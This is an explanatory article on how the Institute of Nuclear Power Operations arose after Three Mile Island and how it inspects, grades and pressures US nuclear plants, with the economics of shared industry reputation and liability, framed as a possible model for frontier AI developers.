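# Industry self-regulation that held up: nuclear power's INPO, other cases, and frontier AI

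## Three Mile Island and the founding of INPO

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is a private, not-for-profit body in Atlanta that inspects and grades every commercial nuclear power plant in the United States. US electric utilities founded it in 1979, the year of the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and they still pay for it and fill nearly all the seats on its board. People who argue that an industry can police itself cite INPO more often than any other case, and some now offer it as a model for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* was the first in-depth account of how US nuclear plants changed after the accident, and it describes self-regulation there as a real but surprising success.

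### What self-regulation means

Under self-regulation, an industry's firms fund and run a body that writes the industry's rules, checks that firms follow them, or enforces them. Government regulators get their authority from law, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses US nuclear plants, can fine an operator or shut down a reactor without the operator's consent.

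Some industries combine private and government regulation. American stockbrokers must by law answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules and punishes members who break them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reviews those rules and can overturn the punishments. Such a body is usually called a self-regulatory organization, or SRO. INPO is not an SRO, because no statute obliges a utility to join it and no agency has to approve its standards. But it works alongside a powerful regulator, so it is hard to say how much INPO alone has contributed to making plants safer.

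Governments often welcome self-regulation because it helps agencies do more with limited money and staff. Pitofsky described this benefit in *Self Regulation and Antitrust* while he was chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the agencies that enforce US competition law. He also warned that established firms can use shared rules to hold back new rivals. In addition, a self-regulatory body has a constant reason to go easy on the firms it judges, because they fund it.

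### The accident

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators of Three Mile Island's Unit 2 stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor's cooling water, which grew hotter and expanded, raising the pressure. A relief valve opened as designed to let some of the cooling water out, and the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

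The operators did not know this. A lamp on their panel went out when the control system signaled the valve to close, and they took this to mean the valve had closed. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor. That level was high because steam forming in the reactor was pushing water up into the tank. They had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, so when the emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the system, they cut the flow back. The top of the core boiled dry, and about half of the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactive material, and people nearby received only small doses. Even so, *Three Mile Island* (Walker, 2004), a history by the NRC's own historian, ranks the accident as the most important event in fifty years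 of US nuclear regulation.

Much the same thing had already happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. On 24 September 1977, eighteen months earlier, the plant lost the water supply to a steam generator, and its relief valve stuck open. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission record, the valve failed because a relay was missing from the control circuit. *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, by Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty that day, describes an event that began almost exactly like the one at Three Mile Island. The Davis-Besse crew also cut back the emergency water, but after about twenty minutes they worked out that the valve was open and shut a second valve to stop the leak. They were also lucky that their reactor was six months old and running at around 9 percent of full power, so its core held far less heat than Three Mile Island's.

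Both reactors came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and at least one engineer there recognized the danger in the Davis-Besse incident. Dunn (1978), in *Operator Interruption of High Pressure Injection*, a memo to the company's licensing manager dated 9 February 1978, raised "a serious concern" that operators might turn off the emergency water too soon during a leak. Dunn wrote that full flow had to continue until the pumps could more than make up for the heat coming off the reactor. The warning stalled inside the company, nobody at the NRC passed the lesson on, and no new instruction reached the control room at Three Mile Island in the thirteen months before the accident.

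This failure matters more to INPO's history than the valve does. One utility had already learned what the next one needed to know, but nobody was responsible for passing it on.

### What the Kemeny Commission found

President Jimmy Carter appointed a twelve-member commission to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, a mathematician and the president of Dartmouth College. The commission reported on 30 October 1979. Dickinson College's *October 30 1979* summarizes its verdict as a mechanical malfunction made worse by operator error and mismanagement.

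"Operator error" is accurate but incomplete as a summary of what the commissioners wrote. They thought the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been a minor incident, and they traced those failures to levels well above the control room. The operators' training covered normal operation and gave them little preparation for a serious accident. Their emergency procedures were confusing. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to silence the unimportant ones. Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, did not have enough people with the knowledge to run it properly.

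The commissioners criticized the NRC just as harshly. They found that it was so preoccupied with licensing new plants that it paid too little attention to the ones already running, and that it tended to equate compliance with its rules with safety. Part of this came from the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission. Walker and Wellock (2010) recount in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* how Congress told the AEC in 1954 both to promote nuclear power and to protect the public from it, and how having both duties damaged the agency's credibility. Congress split the AEC in 1974, but the Kemeny commissioners thought that some of the promotional outlook had survived.

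The commissioners reasoned that, since obeying government rules does not guarantee safety, more rules would not be enough, and the industry must "set and police its own standards of excellence". They wanted utilities to write standards for management and operations as well as equipment, and independent evaluators to check plants against them. They also wanted someone to collect and study operating experience from every plant and quickly get the results to the people who needed them, which nobody had done after Davis-Besse. They suggested that the "recently created" Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could do this work.

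### How the utilities set it up

Plans for INPO were well under way before the presidential commission reported. *Our history*, the institute's own web page, gives the usual account, in which INPO was formally established in December 1979 in response to the commission's recommendations. The formal date is right, but on 5 September Loftness (1979), director of the Washington office of the utilities' joint research institute, had already sent the NRC's chairman a draft paper on the new body, and mentioned that the head of its steering committee would brief the NRC's expert advisers the next day. The executives knew that the commission was sitting, and it seems likely that they hoped to have something to show before it finished.

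The fullest inside account is *The Electric Industry's Response to Current Events*, a talk that John Selby, chairman of Consumers Power Company in Michigan, gave as the Kemeny report was reaching the newspapers. Selby says the work began in April, when the utilities' trade association formed an oversight committee of eight senior utility executives. A second industry committee looked at how companies chose, trained and tested their operators, and it recommended a permanent institute. The oversight committee then named a steering group to build one, led by W. S. Lee of Duke Power and A. J. Pfister of Salt River Project. Utility executives did this work themselves rather than leaving it to their public relations departments or lawyers.

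Selby was frank about one motive, saying that nuclear power "was on trial, probably for its life". The second, which Selby put more gently, was concern about how regulators would respond. Industry engineers had counted roughly two dozen factors that contributed to the accident, and a small change in almost any one of them would have prevented the damage to the core. Selby worried that regulators would order changes to all of them, when a few well-chosen remedies would do more good. Selby also said that regulation contributed less to real safety than the utilities' own efforts. That was probably both a sound engineering judgment and an attempt to limit federal involvement.

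The law did not require plant owners to join INPO, but insurance put pressure on them to do so. The accident had shown how badly a damaged reactor could hurt its owner, so the industry was working on a new insurance plan, and Selby expected participation in INPO to be a condition of cover. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the insurer that the plant operators own, still requires INPO membership.

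INPO began work in 1980 under Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first commander of the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*. Its authority took longer to establish. Wallace (2011), a former utility executive, records in the slides *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* that some members challenged the institute during its first five years. Senior executives reviewed the matter and sided with INPO, giving it more authority and demanding more accountability from the plants. Because INPO depended on its members for money, the dispute could easily have weakened it.

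### What INPO does, and who pays

The best current description of INPO is its own chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. Because INPO is describing itself, the chapter's facts about money and staff are more trustworthy than its remarks about effectiveness. INPO has 22 members and an operating budget of about $110 million, most of it from dues that depend on how many plant sites and reactors each member has. Even if the members paid all of it, they would pay little more than $1 million a year for each of the country's 90-odd reactors.

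Selby had expected a staff of about 200. INPO now has about 305 permanent employees, and people on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months bring the total to roughly 375. For 2025 it expected utilities to lend another 650 people for short assignments, such as joining a team that inspects another utility's plant.

Wallace lists four "cornerstone programs", and they match the gaps that the accident exposed quite closely:

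- **Evaluations.** Teams that include working experts from other utilities visit each plant about every two years, compare it with INPO's standards, and give it a confidential overall grade, with 1 the best.
- **Training.** INPO runs the industry's training academy, and an accrediting board judges whether each plant's training programs are good enough.
- **Analysis of events.** Plants report their failures and near misses to INPO, which studies them and sends the lessons to all the others. Dunn's warning would have had somewhere to go.
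- **Assistance.** A plant that is struggling with, say, one kind of maintenance can ask for help, and INPO will send someone from a plant that does it particularly well.

The NRC, not INPO, has the power to license and fine plants. INPO's standards are meant to exceed the NRC's legal minimum, and the strongest formal step it can take is to suspend a utility's membership. INPO leaves lobbying and publicity for nuclear power to a separate trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, partly because promotion could jeopardize its tax status and partly because plant managers and regulators would have less reason to believe its inspectors if it also promoted the industry.

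Camacho (2026) reported in April, in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, that every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but several start-ups with new reactor designs were balking at joining. In July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026).

### When self-regulation can be said to have held up

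An industry body can last a long time without achieving anything, so its age is weak evidence that it works. A stricter test is whether firms kept complying for decades, whether measured performance improved, and whether the body acted against members that fell short. All three are necessary because each can occur without effective self-regulation. Firms may keep complying because the body requires nothing of them, plants may improve because of new equipment or a tougher government regulator, and one well-publicized punishment may change nothing at other firms.

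INPO does well on the first part. Every organization licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has been a member continuously, through deregulation, mergers and the 2011 Fukushima accident. But membership does not guarantee compliance, and the rest is harder to check from outside because INPO keeps its grades and plant reports confidential. The evidence has to come mostly from public data on plant performance and from the few disputes between INPO and its members that became public.

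## Shared fate: why one company's accident cost all the others

Most of the utilities that paid for INPO had never had a serious accident. Its founding chairman explained their stake in it by saying that, after Three Mile Island, "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) quotes this remark from *Hostages of Each Other* to show how a crisis can reveal a shared fate, in which one firm's accident seriously damages every other firm in the industry.

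Rees builds the book's argument on the same idea. Once executives saw that an accident at the worst-run plant in the country could put the best-run one out of business, they had a reason to care how other companies ran their reactors, and an excuse to interfere. Rees calls the resulting system "communitarian regulation" because it relies more on shared professional standards and peer pressure than on legal penalties.

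### How the damage spreads

People who live near a reactor cannot easily tell whether its operators are better trained than those at Three Mile Island were, so an accident at one plant changes what they think of every plant. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, describes how the public and regulators turned against the US industry after 1979, which hurt its profits and slowed its growth. Reactor accidents have also helped anti-nuclear movements succeed in countries that had no accident, such as Germany and Switzerland. Investors treated the industry as a unit too. A 1983 study cited by Barnett and King found that electric utility shares as a group lost value after Three Mile Island. That accident did not cause all of the industry's later trouble, because nuclear power had been losing ground in the United States since the early 1970s.

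New rules hurt even the plants that the public still trusts. Regulators tend to write one rule for a whole industry, partly because that is easier to administer and partly because they often cannot tell good firms from bad. For instance, when the US government could not work out which chemical companies had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, it charged all of them a cleanup fee. In nuclear power, The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes more regulations and tougher enforcement after 1979. A utility that already trained its operators well still had to pay to comply, as Selby, the Michigan utility chairman, had feared.

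### The Price-Anderson Act

A federal law can also make every operator pay directly for an accident at somebody else's plant. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to limit what a nuclear company could owe the public after an accident, and to make sure that money would be available up to that limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains how the payments work today:

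1. The owner of each plant site buys $500 million of liability insurance, the most that insurers will sell. This pays the first claims.
2. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the operators of all large reactors split the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums, because nobody pays them until after an accident.
3. A surcharge of 5 percent can raise the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool, the total available for one accident is then about $16.3 billion.
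4. Above that, the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

Suppose an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's own insurance would cover $500 million, and the remaining $4.5 billion would be split among the 95 reactors, at about $47 million each. A company with ten reactors would owe about $470 million even if the accident happened on the other side of the country. The law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the company would have about two years to pay. Paying the maximum assessment would take nearly seven years.

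As Trout points out, the scheme does not charge riskier operators more. A well-run plant owes as much as a badly run one, so its owner has an incentive to help prevent accidents at other companies' plants, which is the only way to reduce the chance of a bill.

No accident has triggered these premiums. At the time of Three Mile Island, insurers had $140 million available in the first layer of cover, and according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* they eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The other operators therefore paid nothing under Price-Anderson for the accident, which harmed them through public opinion and new rules instead.

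### A reputation held in common

In 2002, King, Lenox and Barnett explained this kind of harm by arguing that firms in an industry can share a "reputation commons". One firm's bad behavior reduces public trust in all of them, much as one boat's overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone. The commons exists only because outsiders have trouble telling firms apart and so can't judge each one on its own record.

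Ordinary product recalls can also hurt a company's rivals. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study of share prices in which one company's drug recall lowered the shares of 50 rivals by about 1 percent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

Barnett and King then tested the idea on the US chemical industry. Its equivalent of Three Mile Island was a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people in December 1984. The industry's trade association responded with a self-regulatory program called Responsible Care, which began at the end of 1989. Barnett and King measured how far the share prices of other chemical firms departed from their expected path in the five days after each of 92 smaller chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000.

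Before Bhopal, a typical accident cost other firms in the same industry about 0.3 percent of their share price. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, it cost them about 1.1 percent, and afterward the loss was negligible. The timing fits the nuclear case, in which utilities discovered how much they depended on one another only after a disaster. Barnett and King's study does not show that these losses pushed companies to regulate themselves, and they say they are agnostic about that. They also tested whether people had forgotten about Bhopal over time and found no significant evidence of it.

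A shared reputation gives firms a reason to look safe, which doesn't necessarily make them safer. Responsible Care members opened their plants to local officials and the association spent millions on advertising, and Barnett and King suspect that this sort of reassurance is what calmed investors. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Trout recounts that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did. The settlement protected the industry's reputation by keeping information from the public, without improving safety.

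### Why a worthwhile precaution gets skipped

Shared fate does not by itself make companies careful. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose an industry has 50 firms, and an accident costs the firm that has it $2 billion and each of the others $200 million. For $5 million a year, a firm can buy a precaution that cuts its annual probability of an accident by 0.001.

- To the firm that buys it, the precaution is worth 0.001 × $2 billion, or $2 million a year.
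- To the other 49 firms together, it is worth 0.001 × 49 × $0.2 billion, or $9.8 million a year.
- To the whole industry, it is worth $11.8 million a year.

The precaution would bring the industry a net gain of $6.8 million a year, but the firm would lose $3 million, so the firm skips it. No single peer is likely to make up the difference, because each gains only $0.2 million. At least 15 peers would have to give up their entire gain to cover the firm's loss.

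Now suppose all 50 firms face the same choice. The table gives one firm's annual gain or loss, compared with the case where no firm takes the precaution.

| | The other 49 firms take it | The other 49 firms skip it |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm takes it** | gains $6.8 million | loses $3 million |
| **This firm skips it** | gains $9.8 million | no change |

Every firm is better off if all of them take the precaution than if none do. But each firm does $3 million better by skipping it, whatever the others decide. A firm that skips it is free-riding, because it enjoys the industry's good name while leaving others to pay for protecting it. Baniak and Grajzl analyze this problem with a model in which each firm's spending on precautions also lowers the expected damage to every other firm's reputation.

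Given these numbers, firms would want to police each other. A firm would stop refusing the precaution if refusing cost it more than $3 million a year, for example through higher insurance premiums or trouble with its regulator. Each firm could then accept a strict rule because the rule also bound the other 49, and would come out $6.8 million ahead, less its share of the cost of enforcement.

Enforcement, though, creates another opportunity to free-ride, because each firm would rather have the others pay the inspectors and confront the bad operators. In the 1960s, the economist Mancur Olson and the ecologist Garrett Hardin gave reasons like this to expect that such voluntary bodies would never get started. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom later showed that they sometimes do. In her studies of fisheries, forests and groundwater, users protected a shared resource when they could negotiate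 rules, see who was breaking them and enforce them.

Lenox, one of the three scholars behind the reputation commons, warns in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* (2006) that free-riding may lead firms to leave even an established self-regulatory body and eventually cause it to collapse. In their chemical industry study, Barnett and King found that after Responsible Care began, an accident at a member firm did less harm to the rest of the industry, but members got no more protection than companies that had stayed out. A firm that cared only about its share price could therefore have stayed out and saved the cost of joining.

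The illustration also counts only what accidents cost the firms, and peers have no financial reason to insist on preventing damage that none of them will pay for. If a precaution cost $15 million a year, all 50 firms would agree to skip it, even if it would save the plant's neighbors far more than that. In nuclear power, Price-Anderson widens the gap between the damage an accident does and what operators pay by capping their liability, which is why critics call it a subsidy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Fukushima accident in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, while the US industry's liability for a similar accident involving three reactors would stop at $47.8 billion.

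### Did pooled liability produce INPO?

Devanney, a critic of nuclear regulation who wants Price-Anderson repealed, thinks the retrospective premiums led to INPO's creation. In this account, Three Mile Island made plant owners realize that they were one another's insurers, bound by Price-Anderson into a "suicide pact". They immediately set up their own inspectors, though no law or presidential order required it. Reddy makes a milder claim, that INPO emerged partly because operators saw that they might have to pay for other companies' negligence.

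The dates fit this theory poorly. Trout notes that Congress added the pooled premiums in 1975, and that the operators created no effective self-regulatory body until after the accident four years later. The Davis-Besse incident happened between the two, so every operator already had a financial stake in the others' safety when the industry failed to pass on that incident's lesson.

Devanney answers that the meaning of the law hit the owners "belatedly". People do ignore small risks of large losses until something frightening happens, so the delay alone doesn't settle the matter.

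The size of the premiums is a bigger problem for the theory. *Safety-Critical Protective Systems and Margins of Safety* (2020) records that the Act limited operators' liability to $560 million at the time of the accident. Insurance would have covered the first $140 million, leaving at most $420 million to share out. With roughly 70 reactors in operation, that is no more than $6 million per reactor, or $25 million to $30 million in today's money. An owner would have noticed such a bill, but it would hardly have been ruinous. Utilities had far more to lose if the public or the NRC turned against reactors that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Selby stressed both dangers that autumn.

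Pooled liability may do more to keep INPO going than it did to create it. Per reactor, INPO's budget is about $1.2 million a year, and the maximum assessment is now $165.9 million. INPO would therefore pay for itself, even with no other benefit, if it prevented one maximum assessment about every 140 years. Nobody can show that it prevents that many, but the possibility is no longer far-fetched.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) offers a different financial explanation. Price-Anderson covers harm to the public but not damage to the plant, and after Three Mile Island operators realized they had large uninsured risks of their own. In this account, they and their insurer, NEIL, formed INPO in response. Selby's remarks about a new insurance plan support part of this. But a utility that worries only about losing its own reactor has no particular reason to inspect anyone else's. It gains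 one when the owners insure one another's plants, and in late 1979 they were still working out how to do that while INPO was already taking shape. Insurance therefore probably did more to strengthen INPO than to bring it about.

### The same motive in the chemical industry

Chemical companies understood their shared fate as well as the utilities did. After Bhopal, the chairman of Union Carbide said, "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue." Yet the industry's Responsible Care program took five years to start, and at first no outsider checked whether members followed its rules. Studies that Barnett and King cite found that members cut their pollution no faster than other firms.

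Shared fate can explain why the nuclear and chemical industries each organized after a disaster, and why utilities with clean records were willing to pay for INPO. It cannot explain why INPO inspected and graded every member's plants, when an advertising campaign would have been cheaper. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) attributes the success of nuclear self-regulation to peer pressure, a constant threat of government action, and fragile public trust. Chemical companies probably faced less peer pressure and less threat of government action. Barnett and King's sample contained 735 firms with chemical operations, far too many for their chief executives to know one another or to notice every company that was cutting corners.

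## How an INPO inspection works

INPO sends a team into every plant about every two years, so utility executives do not have to find out for themselves which companies are cutting corners. In the 2000s, each visit was normally a full inspection by 15 to 20 people. In 2021, according to INPO's chapter in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2026 national report, INPO began sending a full team about every four years and a smaller one halfway between, with as few as four people if the plant is doing well.

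### The standards

INPO judges plants against its *Performance Objectives and Criteria*, which cover 15 areas. Some areas are departments, such as operations, maintenance and chemistry, while others cut across departments, such as how well the plant learns from mistakes made elsewhere. INPO writes the objectives with its members' advice but makes no exceptions for local difficulties, so a utility whose union contract conflicts with an objective has to resolve the conflict itself. INPO published the current version jointly with the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), an international body founded after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. A full inspection in the United States now counts as a WANO peer review.

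INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) describes the objectives as broad statements that plants will find hard to meet consistently. This is what INPO means by judging plants against "excellence" instead of compliance. An NRC inspector checks specific requirements, and the agency can punish someone only for breaking a rule, but an INPO team can criticize anything that a better plant would do differently. If a pump fails a routine test and the crew repairs it within the time the plant's license allows, the crew has complied. An INPO team might still ask why nobody looked for the cause when the same pump failed last year.

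The Kemeny commissioners criticized the NRC for equating compliance with safety, and INPO has tried not to repeat the mistake. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the report of the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, notes that INPO avoids writing its reports as checklists because it doesn't want plants to start ticking boxes.

Broad standards leave a lot to the inspectors' judgment. Two teams could easily disagree about whether a plant's managers are self-critical enough, though rarely about whether a crew ran a test on time. A utility is more likely to accept a subjective verdict from people who have run reactors themselves, which is a good reason for INPO to borrow so many of its inspectors.

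### Before the visit

Plants send INPO operating data every month. Since 2014 INPO has used this and other information to monitor every plant between inspections. Each employee assigned to this work follows about six plants, looks for early signs of decline, and sends each plant's managers a summary twice a quarter. INPO gives more attention to plants that seem to be declining and expects strong plants to manage on their own.

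The inspectors study these records before they arrive. INPO also sends people to watch the plant at a busy time, such as a refueling outage, when the reactor is off and the maintenance crews have the most to do. *Changing Business as Usual* gives the schedule for a full inspection around 2010, which took five or six weeks:

1. The team spent two weeks preparing and analyzing data from the plant.
2. It spent two weeks at the plant.
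3. It spent a week reviewing its findings and writing the report.
4. It might spend another week going over the report with INPO's president.

### At the plant

In 2010 a typical team had about 20 members. About a third were permanent INPO inspectors, another third were utility employees on long-term loan to INPO, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. An inspector did four or five inspections a year on average. According to INPO's 2007 account, teams also included an industry executive as an adviser and some peers from the host utility, who would know the plant well but were hardly independent. Full teams now have 18 to 25 people.

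Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes two weeks on site spent watching the plant at work and reviewing its data. Inspectors watch control-room crews deal with simulated emergencies, and they try to see any startups, shutdowns or fire drills that happen during the visit. They also examine how the plant investigates its own problems and whether the fixes last. The team leader concentrates on the managers. Watching matters because an experienced operator will notice problems that the plant's logs may not show, such as a crew silencing an alarm without discussing it.

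INPO has also tried returning to the plant to check its draft findings. USA Communications' *New INPO evaluation process pilots at Prairie Island* (2019) describes a trial at a Minnesota plant. The full team spent a week there and a second week in Atlanta starting its report, and then a smaller group went back to confirm the findings.

The smaller visits that began in 2021 have a basic team of four: the employee who monitors the plant, a specialist in how organizations work, a representative for the final meeting with the utility, and one peer from the industry. INPO adds people if the monitoring data look worrying, and it can enlarge the team during the visit. It made the change partly to reduce the burden on plants that consistently do well. This is a sensible use of inspectors, but four people cannot observe as much as 20, so INPO relies more on the data to find problems.

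### The exit meeting and the grade

The inspection ends with an exit meeting, where INPO presents the results to the utility's chief executive. These include the plant's strengths, the areas it needs to improve, and an assessment of its safety culture, meaning how far managers and staff put safety first in practice. The team often adds impressions it could not prove, so that the chief executive hears about a vague worry while there is still time to act on it.

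The chief executive also learns the plant's overall grade. The grading began in 1983, when INPO prepared a set of indicators on each plant for its annual meeting of chief executives. One was a judgment of the plant's overall performance, based on inspections and the opinions of INPO's managers. The board then decided that INPO should make such a judgment after every inspection and share it privately with the chief executive. INPO later turned the judgment into a number from 1 to 5.

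After an inspection in December 1985, INPO placed the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in its lowest category, "marginal (5)", according to a letter from INPO's president that Austin (1988) forwarded to the NRC on the company's behalf. The scale still has five grades, but INPO last gave a 5 in the late 1980s.

According to INPO, plants rated 1 or 2 have strong leaders, excellent equipment and a habit of self-criticism. Those rated 3 or 4 may have widespread equipment problems, managers with low standards, or staff who lack basic knowledge. A 5 means the plant's safety margin is substantially smaller than it should be. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that a 5 triggers a shutdown, but it didn't in the 1980s. Peach Bottom kept its license to run for more than a year after its first 5, until the NRC ordered it to shut down.

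Around 2010, about 40 percent of plants had a grade of 1, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or 4. INPO reports that the lower groups have shrunk since. High grades could mean the plants are good or the grading is lenient. INPO argued in 2007 that the share of plants in the top two groups had stayed fairly steady while its standards rose, which would mean plants had improved. But INPO sets both the standards and the grades, so outsiders need other evidence to check this.

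### The response and the follow-up

The utility responds in writing to each problem the team identified and commits to specific action, and INPO includes the response in its final report. The next team checks whether the action worked. INPO sometimes checks sooner than the usual two years. After Peach Bottom's bad inspection in December 1985, INPO sent a small team for a "progress check" in April and brought the next full inspection forward to October.

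INPO also inspects company headquarters, because executives there decide on major modifications, staffing and other support for the plants. It does this every six years, with a follow-up about halfway between inspections. For technical problems that affect many plants, INPO sends small specialist teams, which typically prepare for a week and then spend a week on site. It made 54 such visits in 2006.

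### How lessons travel between plants

An inspection can find problems at only one plant, so INPO's other main job is to make sure every plant hears about problems at the others. Nobody did this after the Davis-Besse incident in 1977. Plants have to report the most urgent events to INPO within six working days of discovering them. They have about 30 days for a first report on less urgent events and 90 days for a complete report on routine ones. INPO's analysts then decide whether an event matters to other plants. If it does, INPO can issue a report at one of four levels.

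| Level | What the report contains | What plants must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommendations after a significant event, or on a critical issue or worsening trend | Carry them out |
| 2 | Recommendations on a wider concern that could affect safety or reliability | Carry them out |
| 3 | News of an important event and its lessons | Review it and act if appropriate |
| 4 | Analysis of a notable trend | Review it and act if appropriate |

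Inspection teams later check whether plants have acted on the recommendations. INPO shares written lessons from its inspections without naming the plant, so a utility can help others learn from its mistakes without being identified.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant found serious corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. INPO sent every plant a report that traced the damage partly to a weak safety culture. INPO recommended that all managers and supervisors discuss the case, that plants regularly examine their own attitudes to safety, and that staff find the cause of any unexplained abnormal reading. INPO says that every US plant carried out these recommendations and that its teams reviewed the results.

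Pooling reports also reveals patterns that don't show up at any single plant. Between 1999 and 2003, main generator failures doubled, and the resulting scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) rose from about two a year nationwide to about five. The country had roughly 100 reactors, so even at the higher rate a typical reactor would have had one such scram every 20 years, and its owner would have had no reason to suspect a trend. INPO saw the trend in the combined data and began sending specialists to inspect generators in 2004. Three years later it reported that the trend had stabilized.

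### How INPO accredits training

The operators at Three Mile Island had followed their training, so INPO also checks what plants teach. Accreditation covers about a dozen training programs at each plant, including those for reactor operators, electricians and chemistry technicians. The utility first evaluates its own program, with help from INPO. A team of INPO and industry staff then inspects it, and the National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether it meets the standard. The board can grant or renew accreditation, put a program on probation, or withdraw its approval. It used to renew each program every four years and now renews it every six.

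INPO organizes the accrediting board but does not make its decisions. Five members sit on each case, and in 2007 INPO's rules allowed no more than two to come from utilities. The others come from colleges, training departments in other industries, and a list of people nominated by the NRC. Outsiders therefore have a majority, which they do not have on INPO's own board or its inspection teams. That majority makes it easier for the NRC to rely on accreditation when enforcing its training rule.

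### Why the reports are secret

INPO depends on plant workers to tell its inspectors what is going wrong. It argues that workers will speak frankly only if they trust INPO to keep what they say private and use it to help the plant improve. Utilities therefore agree to keep INPO's reports within the company, not to use what they learn from INPO to gain a competitive advantage, and to avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits.

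The insurer NEIL can read INPO's inspection reports, and INPO encourages plants to let NRC staff read them on site. When INPO finds a reportable violation of federal rules, it tells the utility first. If the utility does not report the violation to the NRC, INPO has to make sure the agency finds out.

Claims Journal reported in 2010 that executives credited INPO's success to private but highly critical peer review rather than penalties or public embarrassment. They had an obvious interest in keeping the criticism private, but comparing INPO's grades with the government's gives their argument some support. The NRC publishes its assessments, and for 2025 it put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its top category. Around 2010, INPO gave its top grade to only about 40 percent of plants. The two scales measure different things, so this doesn't prove that secrecy makes INPO stricter, but INPO clearly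 gives different grades to plants that get the same public rating.

The secrecy that allows this candor also leaves the public less informed. People who live near a plant cannot find out whether INPO gave it a 1 or a 4, and independent researchers cannot test whether the grades predict accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough and has questioned whether a body that depends on the industry's money can be impartial. INPO's secrecy makes both complaints hard to settle, and a dispute over access to its reports reached federal court. The Peach Bottom letter is marked "private & confidential", and outsiders can read it only because the company gave it to the NRC.

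### How it compares with government inspection

In April 2026 the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process was "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Scott Morris, a former NRC official and now an industry consultant, said much the same.

NRC inspectors check compliance in specific areas. INPO's inspections are more intrusive because its teams also judge how well executives lead and whether the staff are honest with themselves about problems. INPO does not appear to spend more time at plants than the NRC does. An INPO team of twenty working 40-hour weeks would put in 1,600 hours during two weeks on site, while the NRC's basic inspection program takes thousands of hours for each reactor. INPO may also have an advantage in expertise, because it can match industry salaries and government agencies usually cannot.

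Nieh had a reason to praise INPO, because he had defended plans for fewer NRC inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the total reduction in baseline inspection hours at 38 percent, including proposed changes to security inspections. One cut affects work similar to INPO's. According to NRC staff slides, the team that examines how a plant finds and fixes its problems will shrink from four people to two and visit every three years. INPO has also scaled back its visits to strong plants, so those plants will get less inspection from both bodies, and oversight will depend more on the problems they find and report themselves.

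## What happens to a plant that scores badly

INPO cannot fine a utility or close its plant, so when a plant gets a low grade, INPO has to pressure the company's executives. It starts in private, then involves their industry peers, the company's insurer and its board. As a last resort, it can suspend the company's membership. In the 1980s the Philadelphia Electric Company resisted most of this pressure for more than two years, and documents from the case show which kinds of pressure worked.

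### In front of the other chief executives

The pressure begins at the exit meeting, where the chief executive learns the grade. In the 1980s, INPO's president might also send a letter if the grade was low. Very few people outside the company knew about the grade or the letter, so an executive who disagreed could carry on much as before.

INPO holds a yearly conference for senior executives, usually in November. *Changing Business as Usual* describes how it worked around 2010. INPO's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and told them the grade of every plant in the country. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. Executives with weak plants typically described what they were doing to improve them, and others might offer to lend staff. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, a grade that one former chief nuclear officer compared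 to an Academy Award. An article on Reliabilityweb by a former manager at the nuclear operator Exelon goes a little further and describes a forced ranking of plants from best to worst.

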